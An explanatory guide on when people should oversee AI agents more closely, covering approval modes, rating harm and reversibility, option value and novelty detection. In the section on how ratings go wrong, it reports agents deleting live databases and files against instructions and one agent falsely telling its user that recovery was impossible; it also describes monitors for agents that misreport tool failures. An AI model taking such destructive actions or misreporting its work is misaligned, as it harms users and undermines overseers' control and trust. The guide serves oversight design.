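# Deciding when a human should oversee an AI agent more closely

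## What closer oversight of an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, databases, payments or machines. Human oversight means people approving, watching, stopping or checking those actions. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, sends $40 back to the customer's card and writes a reply. A simple chatbot could only write the reply. Because the agent also sends the money, the shop pays the wrong amount before anyone knows if the agent matches the complaint to the wrong order.

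There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps toward a goal that a user sets. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal. The shop in the example can therefore reduce its risk in two ways. It can cap the payment tool at $100, which shrinks the action-space and needs no human attention afterwards, or it can leave the tool unchanged and have a person review payments before they go through. Closer oversight means taking the second approach and involving people earlier, more often or in more detail, up to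 approving every action.

### The forms of oversight

Under prior approval, the agent proposes each action and carries it out only after a person consents. People often call this "human in the loop". A clerk at the shop who approves each refund can stop any error she recognises before it costs money, but not an error that the proposal hides. For example, if the agent pulls up the wrong order and writes a tidy summary of it, she sees only the summary. She also cannot prevent harm from delays, such as when refunds sit in a queue all weekend.

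An approval requirement also has to prevent the agent from acting until a person approves. IMDA advises companies to enforce this in the surrounding software where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that appears only in its instructions. It also recommends that the system refuse the action by default when no supervisor is reachable.

A looser arrangement requires approval only for chosen steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where the agent pauses to get permission, clarification or other input from a person. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, has different approval rules for different actions. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session. Approval to run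 a system command can be permanent for a given project or command, but a suspicious variation on an approved command triggers a new request.

With checkpoints, a human can prevent errors only at the checkpoints themselves. A list of actions that need approval may omit a dangerous one. If the rule is general, such as "ask before anything consequential", the agent itself has to recognise which actions are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this as an open problem in agent design.

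With live monitoring, usually called "human on the loop", a person watches the agent act and can stop it. If an agent is issuing wrong refunds, she can prevent the tenth and perhaps the second, but seldom the first, because the agent does not wait for her approval. How much she can prevent depends on whether she notices the problem and reacts before the next action takes effect. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. If the button is only an off-switch, it halts everything, including work that was going well, and may leave a task half done, with the refund paid and the order still marked as open.

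In a later audit, a human checks all or a sample of the agent's actions after they are done. An audit cannot prevent the errors it finds, but it can lead people to undo them, compensate anyone harmed, and change the rules so that the same errors do not recur. Sampling is much better at catching repeated errors than single ones. If an auditor checks a random 5% of refunds, she has a 5% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once, and about a 92% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that occurs fifty times.

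When an agent acts with nobody approving or watching, the human is usually said to be "out of the loop," even if an audit follows. People use all three loop terms loosely, and a company that advertises a human in the loop may only mean that an employee reads a weekly report. It is safer to ask when the human can act and what she can still change then.

### Why people cannot review everything

Suppose the shop receives 3,000 refund requests a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking all of them takes 100 hours, or more than twelve clerks working eight-hour shifts, so the shop might as well process the refunds by hand. If clerks check only the 150 requests above $100, one person can do the work in five hours. IMDA concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is "impractical at scale". It adds that agents decide so quickly that oversight may fail to catch an unauthorised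 action before it does harm.

Agents also work for longer than anyone can watch. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tasks that Anthropic's Claude Code worked on for several days.

People overseeing an AI agent tend to run out of attention before they run out of time. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at what they approve. By Anthropic's count, users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, which leaves plenty of time for fatigue to set in. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether, by using a setting that switches off every permission prompt. Anthropic calls this setting unsafe in most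 situations.

Many users shift on their own from approving an agent's actions in advance to monitoring it as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. These findings do not show whether the interruptions catch the errors that step-by-step approval would have caught.

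Adding a person can even make the work worse. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) builds on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the human, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone; when the human was better, it did 0.46 better than the human alone. These are averages, though, and much oversight exists for rare cases. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a human may be worth adding even when the AI performs better on average, because the human can reduce the chance of rare but very serious errors. That argument holds only if the reviewer catches such errors, and reviewers often miss them.

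### Six criteria and three questions

If attention is scarce, it should go where it prevents the most harm. That depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether a human could stop it in time.

Four criteria bear on likelihood:

- Novelty is how far a task lies from what the agent has been through in tests or under review, as when the refund agent meets its first purchase made partly with a gift card.
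- Ambiguity is present when the instructions or the situation allow more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different actions: a customer who writes "please sort this out" may want a refund or a new kettle.
- Reliability uncertainty is how little anyone knows about the agent's error rate, which is different from the rate being high; twenty correct refunds reveal far less than two thousand.
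- Established trust is confidence in the agent for a stated kind of task, based on a reviewed track record, and it is the one criterion of the six that argues only for looser oversight.

The consequences of an error depend on its severity and reversibility, which count as one criterion here. Severity is how much harm the error would do to everyone affected. Reversibility is whether someone could undo it, and how much time, money and effort that would take. The remaining criterion is time, or how long a human has to step in compared with how long she needs. Reversibility matters here too, because she has longer to step in if she can still undo the action later.

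Organisations already ask versions of these questions. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each. For example, task complexity makes errors more likely, and irreversible actions increase their impact. Dayos, an enterprise software company in IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets scored as low-severity and fully reversible, so the agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. When mappings between connected systems need correcting, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle security changes.

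The rule for security changes shows that closer oversight is only one option. When an error would be grave and no reviewer could be relied on to stop it, it is better to bar the agent from taking the action than to add a reviewer.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of humans and machines, which suggested that designers should give each task to whichever was better at it. Much of the list is now out of date because sensors and computers have improved.

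In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance, often with poor visibility and a delayed signal. Complete manual control was slow and full autonomy was not possible, so they were interested in the options in between. They described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At level 5, the computer needs the human's prior approval to carry out its suggestion. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

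Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replied that the scale in the original report was never intended for that purpose.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered guidance on how much of a task to automate. It divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets each stage have its own level of automation. The refund agent, for example, could read and analyse every complaint unaided but still need approval to pay. To choose the levels, a designer first considers how the automation affects the people working with it, including their workload,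 their awareness of the situation and their skills. The designer then considers secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions can do. These two criteria are early versions of the questions above about likelihood and harm.

Feng and colleagues, in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treat an AI agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one that runs simple calculations unattended may have high autonomy. They define five levels of autonomy, each named for the role left to the user.

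| Level and role | What the user does | How the user can change what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and shares the tasks with the agent | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
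| 4. Approver | Resolves problems the agent cannot, and signs off consequential actions | Can accept or reject at those points |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity logs | Has only an emergency off-switch |

The essay describes these roles but does not prescribe one for any given task. It proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. If the tools or the environment changed, the certificate would have to be renewed.

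Later frameworks have borrowed the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to help sort a company's agents into risk tiers, with stricter controls at higher levels. But other scales number their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. If a policy requires sign-off for "level 3 agents" without naming the scale, two readers could interpret it quite differently.

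Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy because it hides the factors that most determine risk. They would separately assess what the agent has authority to change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. They note that a narrow coding agent whose changes all appear in a comparison of old and new files may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent clicking through someone's account. The same agent can also operate at several levels of autonomy. CodeBuddy, for example, reads files freely but waits for permission to edit them. For both reasons, it makes more sense to set oversight for an action class, a group of actions similar enough to share one rule, such as refunds under $100, than for the agent as a whole.

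## Rating how bad an error would be and whether it can be undone

To set a sensible rule for its refund agent, the shop needs to know what damage the agent could do by mistake. The shop lists the agent's possible actions, groups them into action classes, and rates each class on how much harm an error would do, how many people it would affect, how long it would go unnoticed, and how fully it could be undone. It estimates the probability of an error separately, because an agent that rarely fails can still do great damage when it does.

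### Listing and grouping the actions

Listing the agent's tools is only a first step, because what a tool does also depends on its arguments, the details the agent fills in each time it uses the tool. The shop's messaging tool, for example, takes a recipient and a text. A mistake in a message to one customer confuses one person, but the same mistake sent to the shop's mailing list reaches 40,000, so these uses belong in different action classes.

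Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used this method to rate 536 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Each tool starts with the rating of the worst thing it can do, and a rule can then lower the rating for a narrower use. Waghmare and Sufi advise that such a rule should define the safe use exactly rather than just check that no dangerous word appears. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, may still call a function that changes something. An unrated action counts as irreversible by default.

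This method is harder to apply to agents that work through a screen, because their tools may be little more than "click" and "type". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The action classes for such an agent have to describe what the click does, such as confirming a payment. If the surrounding software cannot distinguish a click that confirms a payment from any other click, it is safest to rate every click by the worst thing the agent's account permits.

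### Rating the size of the harm

The number of people affected can matter more than the harm to each. Overcharging for delivery by $5 on 10,000 orders takes $50,000 from customers. How long an error goes unnoticed also matters, because it may keep repeating and some chances to undo it expire. Customers complain within days if a refund is too small but often say nothing if it is too large, so the shop may not discover the overpayments until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month.

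IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe the impact of an error would be:

- The field of use: moving money tolerates less error than summarising internal meetings, and failures matter more when many critical processes depend on the agent.
- Access to sensitive data, which is riskier if the agent can store the data from one session to the next.
- Access to external systems, since the agent could leak data to them or disrupt them with too many requests.
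- The scope of its actions: whether it can change data or only read it, and whether it has a few fixed tools or can operate any screen.
- Reversibility: an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it cannot take back an email to someone outside the organisation.

The list helps find where harm could come from. It is less useful for ranking two classes of action by the same agent, because most of the factors describe the agent's whole job. It also omits the number of people affected and the time until someone notices, so the shop would have to add both.

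A numerical scale makes ranking easier if its numbers have fixed meanings. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an AI model graded the harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10, with three anchor points. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is harm to a system in live use, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking its entire source code. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action, so that Anthropic could separate harm the user requested from harm the agent did on its own initiative.

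The anchors let two people working independently give roughly the same score to the same deletion. But they were written for coding and describe harm to the user's own work or company, so a leaked medical record, which mainly harms the patient, has no obvious place on the scale. The scale also combines severity and reversibility in one number, so a 5 could mean a moderate but permanent loss or a larger one that someone can repair within hours. An organisation using this approach should write its own anchors and rate reversibility separately.

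### Telling technical undo from real undo

Many programs have an undo command, but it often restores less than people expect. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, a clerk can delete the message from the shop's outbox, but the recipient has already read it. Deleting a signed contract does not release the company from it. The shop can change a leaked password, but whoever copied it may already have used it.

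Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for true restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever has to undo the action must already have the authority to put that state back, without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes:

- No effect: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- Restorable: all three conditions hold.
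- Compensable: a further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost.
- Hard to recover: recovery needs a human, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort.
- Irreversible: nothing can recall the effect or make up for it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) draws the last line slightly differently and also counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but prohibitively expensive. For the shop, the ratings might look like this (the figures are invented):

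| Action class | Harm from a plausible error | People affected | Time until noticed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None while the data stay in the shop | None | Not applicable | No effect |
| Correct an order record | Parcel goes to the wrong address | One | Days | Restorable until the parcel leaves |
| Book a courier to collect a broken item | Wasted trip | One | A day | Compensable: cancelling costs $5 |
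| Refund under $100 | Shop loses up to $100 | The shop | Up to a month | Hard to recover: the customer must agree to repay |
| Reply to one customer | Confusion, or a promise the shop must keep | One | Hours or days | Irreversible |
| Email the mailing list | The same for every recipient | 40,000 | Minutes | Irreversible |

Neither kind of email can be unsent, but an error in one could do much more harm than an error in the other. If the shop required approval for every irreversible action, a clerk would have to read every reply the agent writes.

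An experiment by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, suggests that a rule based on reversibility alone can make agents worse at completing their tasks. Before an agent changed anything, their software looked for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and it blocked the action if it found no good enough sequence. They tested it with six AI models on simulated customer-service tasks. Four of the models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six scored lower on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it may have been right to block some of the actions.

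Irreversible actions may be a small share of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions taken through the company's public interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share is typical, a company could review every irreversible action and leave more than 99% of actions unreviewed. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files. The share may be higher for the refund agent, which writes to a customer in every case it handles.

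Ratings of reversibility also depend heavily on who makes them. Sufi reviewed a sample of the 536 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, so it helps to record the reason for each rating.

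A company can sometimes make an action more reversible instead of adding a reviewer. For example, if the software saves a copy of a file before the agent edits it, the edit can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rate the edit as more reversible only if the software confirms, before the agent acts, that the copy was saved. Even then, restoring the copy can destroy other people's work. In their tests, when a colleague edited the file after the agent did, restoring the saved version erased the colleague's work every time. Removing only the agent's change preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a human.

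### Which actions people want to approve

People who use agents seem to care about the difference between a suggestion and an action they cannot undo. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

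The task that the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes, working out which file to submit as a final assignment, got the lowest score. The agent only gave an answer, and the student could check it before submitting anything. For the email, all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as a risk. One had told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission.

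The study cannot show that irreversibility was the cause. The email also went to an outsider, and students rated the agent's success lowest on that task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first. The scores also measure what people want to approve. They don't measure whether people would catch a mistake if asked to approve an action.

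### Why irreversibility counts beyond expected loss

A simple way to use the ratings is to multiply each harm by its probability and let the agent act whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. But this leaves out the option of finding out more before acting.

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so under the simple rule the agent acts. Now suppose the agent can first run a check that reveals whether the action would be an error but lowers the payoff by 1. It then acts only in the 90% of cases where the action is right, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, twice as much as acting without the check.

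If someone could undo the error for a total loss of 2, acting at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. Checking first would still be worth 8, so it would no longer be the better choice. When an error is easy to undo, the agent can act, see what happens and reverse the action if necessary, whereas it would discover a permanent error too late to fix it.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", or "quasi-option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about nature, and Claude Henry did so in the same year. In the basic model, someone can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, its future benefits are uncertain, and the uncertainty disappears before the second decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option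 Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the future benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what a person gets by learning the truth and then choosing the better option. The second is what she gets by choosing now on the basis of averages. The first is never smaller, because someone who knows the truth can always make the same choice as before or a better one.

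In the example, A is the result of acting and B is the result of doing nothing, which is zero. When the error is permanent, the formula gives 9 − 4 = 5, so a perfect check is worth up to 5. When the error is easy to undo, the formula gives 9 − 8.8 = 0.2. This holds even if no one dislikes risk. Irreversibility raises the value of checking before acting, and adding it to the severity score as an extra harm would count it twice.

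The OECD names three conditions for this argument: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A reviewer who sees only what the agent saw may learn little. If she stops only a share c of the errors, the check in the example is worth 9 − 5 × (1 − c) − 1. That is more than the 4 from acting at once only if she stops more than 20% of the errors, even assuming she never blocks a correct action.

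Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Sometimes people can get the information only by acting. The shop may not learn that customers misread its new returns policy until it has emailed some of them. It would learn nothing by waiting, but it could send the email to 50 customers before 40,000.

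### How ratings go wrong

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry network SaaStr, while he was using the agent to build an application. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that the agent did this during a code freeze and after repeated instructions not to change anything. The deleted database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. Deleting a live database would score at least 7 on Anthropic's later scale.

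The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. But the rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation had already stated that rollback covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether an error can be undone, and so is a recovery feature that the user has never tried.

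Replit's backups turned out to be better than the user feared, but PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its backups along with its live database in April 2026. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how a coding agent deleted the database and the backups disappeared too because they were on the same storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. On the blog of Railway, the hosting company, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the programming interface.

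A person rating "delete a volume" from the website would have called it restorable, but a volume deleted by the agent's route was not. To rate a backup properly, someone has to test restoring from it, confirm that the agent cannot delete it, and note how long a restore takes and when it stops being possible. Even the new 48-hour window is too short if the agent deletes something on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday.

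The same command can also be harmless in one place and grave in another. Deleting a database is routine when it is a practice copy, and after Lemkin's loss, Replit began separating practice databases from live ones automatically. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which an agent had instructions to change only a test copy of a project. The agent misread where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that links one folder to another, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. Anthropic notes that "pushing" code, which means sending it to a shared store, can be routine if the store is private or a leak if it is public, so its software looks up the destination before it allows the push. The software has to check this at the moment of the action because a rating made months earlier cannot include the destination.

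Finally, small actions can add up even if each one is easy to reverse. One mistaken $40 refund hardly matters to a shop, but 500 of them cost $20,000, and the shop would have to ask 500 customers for the money back. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step. This catches a single irreversible step among many harmless ones, but a thousand steps that are each slightly hard to reverse score no worse than one. IMDA describes errors that grow from step to step, such as an invented inventory figure that leads an agent to order far too much. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% doesn't account for these combined effects, because the company could examine only single actions, not the sequences they belonged to.

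Actions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file can leak its contents by looking up a web page. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this on recorded agent runs. Once the agent had read any data, the rule treated every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing. All 11 additional catches came from treating web lookups as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

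When an action is repeated, the shop can rate the severity of the combined total as well as that of each action. For example, refunds under $100 might form one action class until they total $2,000 in a day, and any beyond that total would belong to a class with a higher severity rating.

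## Judging how new the task is

Severity and reversibility determine how much harm an error would do. Novelty matters when estimating how likely an error is, because earlier results are weaker evidence of how the agent will do on an unfamiliar task.

A task can be new to the agent, to the organisation or to the person overseeing the agent, and each case needs a different response.

| New to | Example from the shop | What it calls for |
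|---|---|---|
| The agent | A purchase made partly with a gift card, when the tests included none | Tests on similar cases, then prior approval until there is a reviewed record |
| The organisation | A flood destroyed the parcel, and the refund policy does not mention floods | A decision by someone with the authority to set policy, then a written rule |
| The overseer | A customer cites Polish consumer law, which the clerk does not know | A reviewer who knows the subject, or a smaller task that the clerk can judge |

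A clerk's approval does not solve the flood case, because if the shop has no rule, two clerks may decide identical requests differently, however carefully they check the agent's work.

### How success changes under new conditions

The drop can be very large. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 AI models simulated system-administration jobs, each made up of five tasks. With ordinary tool names such as "read_file", the models completed 93% of the jobs on average. When random codes replaced the names and the tools had no descriptions, they completed 32%. When the researchers also reassigned the codes between tasks, made some actions fail at random and set step limits, the average fell to 3%. With the random codes alone, GPT-5.4 dropped from 100% to 10%, while Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every job. Claude Sonnet 5 completed none once all the changes applied. Real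 tools rarely lose their names altogether, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and slow loading can also make agents less reliable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents that work through a screen, with and without such disturbances. Each agent had three attempts at each task. With disturbances, the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original level. The best agent's share fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Unsafe actions also became more common. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use avoided them in 98.6% of undisturbed runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones.

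How different a page looks is a poor guide to how new it is for an agent. In the same experiment, changes in appearance reduced success by 16.0% on average, while changes in timing reduced it by 35.3%. In *Affora* (2026), a study of interface design, agents succeeded in every attempt across the unusual themes and layouts tested. In another comparison, success rose from 43% to 67% when the researchers corrected the information in the code about what each control does, and to 90% when they also made the available choices and the current state explicit. The shop should therefore worry less about new colours on its payment page than about a new delay before the confirmation appears, which might lead the agent to pay twice.

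Agents with similar scores on familiar work can differ greatly on unfamiliar work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) compared six coding agents. They scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test that uses real problems from popular Python projects, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on short problems in four obscure programming languages. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest in the obscure languages, though it had scored higher than two of the other agents on the standard test.

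But how much novelty limits an agent can depend on how the agent is allowed to work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) had earlier reported scores of 0–11% on problems of this kind when models had to write the code in one pass. The later agents could run their code and correct it, and the strongest ones also wrote Python programs to generate the obscure code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade the use of such programs, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 80 problems in one of the languages, down from 79.

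Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, have risen even faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the best verified score for a leading model as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with ARC Prize's standard software around the model. At the same effort setting, it scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. An organisation should therefore test the model with the software and settings it will use.

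### Writing down what the agent is approved for

To judge whether a task is new, the shop can compare it with the agent's tests and with logs of work that someone has reviewed. Unreviewed logs show only that the agent attempted such tasks, not that it did them correctly. The shop can compare one feature at a time: the type of request, the language, the payment method, the amount, the tools and the version of the refund policy. But this can miss new combinations. For example, the shop may have tested gift-card refunds and refunds in French, but never a gift-card refund in French. If each of these six features had four possible values, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, so the shop has to decide which are likely to matter. How many reviewed cases it needs for each is a statistical question about reliability.

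Makers of automated vehicles write such limits down in advance. A driving system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. Outside those conditions, the system should hand control to a driver or stop safely. An operational design domain for the refund agent might cover refunds under $100 on card payments, requested in English or French and handled under the March version of the policy with four named tools. Any other request would go to a clerk. As with approval rules, the surrounding software should check these conditions wherever it can.

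The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sets a similar limit on agents that come with software it buys. By default, these agents can act only within their vendor's product, because the vendor may not have thoroughly tested actions that involve other products.

A written domain covers only the conditions that someone thought of. The shop's list would let the flood case through, as long as the customer paid by card and wanted less than $100.

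New tools are easier to recognise, because software can check whether the agent has used them before. Under first-use approval, the agent needs a human's consent the first time it uses a tool and can then use it without asking. However, one harmless use is little evidence that later uses will be harmless. A messaging tool that sent an apology to one customer can also write to the whole mailing list, so the approval should state which uses it covers.

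Approval can also go out of date. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers, over periods of up to 77 days. Seven tools' responses drifted, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of the seven report the weather or air quality, where answers ought to change, but one recommendation tool's answers moved steadily further from the originals. First-use approval should therefore expire after a set time, or the shop should regularly repeat a few known requests and compare the answers.

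Adding a tool can disrupt even tasks that do not need it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, renamed the inputs that small open models had to supply to tools, added outdated examples to the instructions, and added tools that looked similar to the right ones. The extra tools caused most of the drop in performance. When the shop adds a tool, it should test the new tool and retest the old tasks.

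Outlier flags can catch some cases that nobody anticipated. IMDA suggests requiring approval when an agent opens a database outside its job or chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the shop flagged the most unusual 1% of its 3,000 daily requests, a clerk spending two minutes on each could check all 30 in an hour, although unusual cases probably take longer. Flags can also miss important changes or raise too many alarms, so *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) uses both harmful and harmless changes to test software that finds outdated agent procedures.

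### Detecting unfamiliar inputs automatically

Software can also score how unfamiliar each request is. Researchers call this "out-of-distribution detection" because it looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. The shop would instead compare new requests with those it has tested.

One common method starts by turning every tested request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software does the same for a new request and finds the closest match. The novelty score is

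1 − max cos(x, xᵢ),

where x is the embedding of the new request, each xᵢ is the embedding of a tested request, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a request that closely matches a tested one scores near 0. Requests above a chosen threshold go to a person. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple cosine detectors are highly effective with language models.

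Another method in the survey compares a general model with a copy trained further on familiar material. If the copy assigns a much higher probability to a request than the general model does, the request is probably familiar. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses a related measure, perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Perplexity was far higher than random guessing would give for puzzle games such as Sokoban, but far lower for a simulated online shop.

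These detectors can support AI monitors, which check an agent's behaviour for signs of misconduct. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on types of misconduct that were absent from their training data. In one example, a tool fails but the assistant tells the user it worked. In the training data, tools had always worked. The monitors often missed these new types of misconduct, and adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs helped.

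The main weakness of judging a task's novelty by how unusual its text is is that the two can differ. A complaint written in verse scores as very unfamiliar but may need only an ordinary refund. If the shop changed its refund policy an hour ago, an ordinary complaint still scores as familiar, even though the agent now has to handle it differently.

Agents can mistake a new task for a familiar one. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the name of a familiar tool but changed its description to forbid its use. A small model lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions trained further on examples of correct tool use lost 50 or more, apparently because they had learned to rely on the name. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, these versions should have refused to continue, but they did so in less than 1% of cases. After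 the researchers added examples of failure to the training, the refusal rate rose to at least 97.8%. The study tested only one small model this way, but it shows why an agent that never asks for help may still be facing unfamiliar tasks.

Some errors are easy to catch even if nobody noticed the change that caused them. In the experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the changes caused the main model to fail 67 tasks it had previously done correctly. In 65 of them, the agent sent the tool an invalid or incomplete request, which a simple automatic check could detect.

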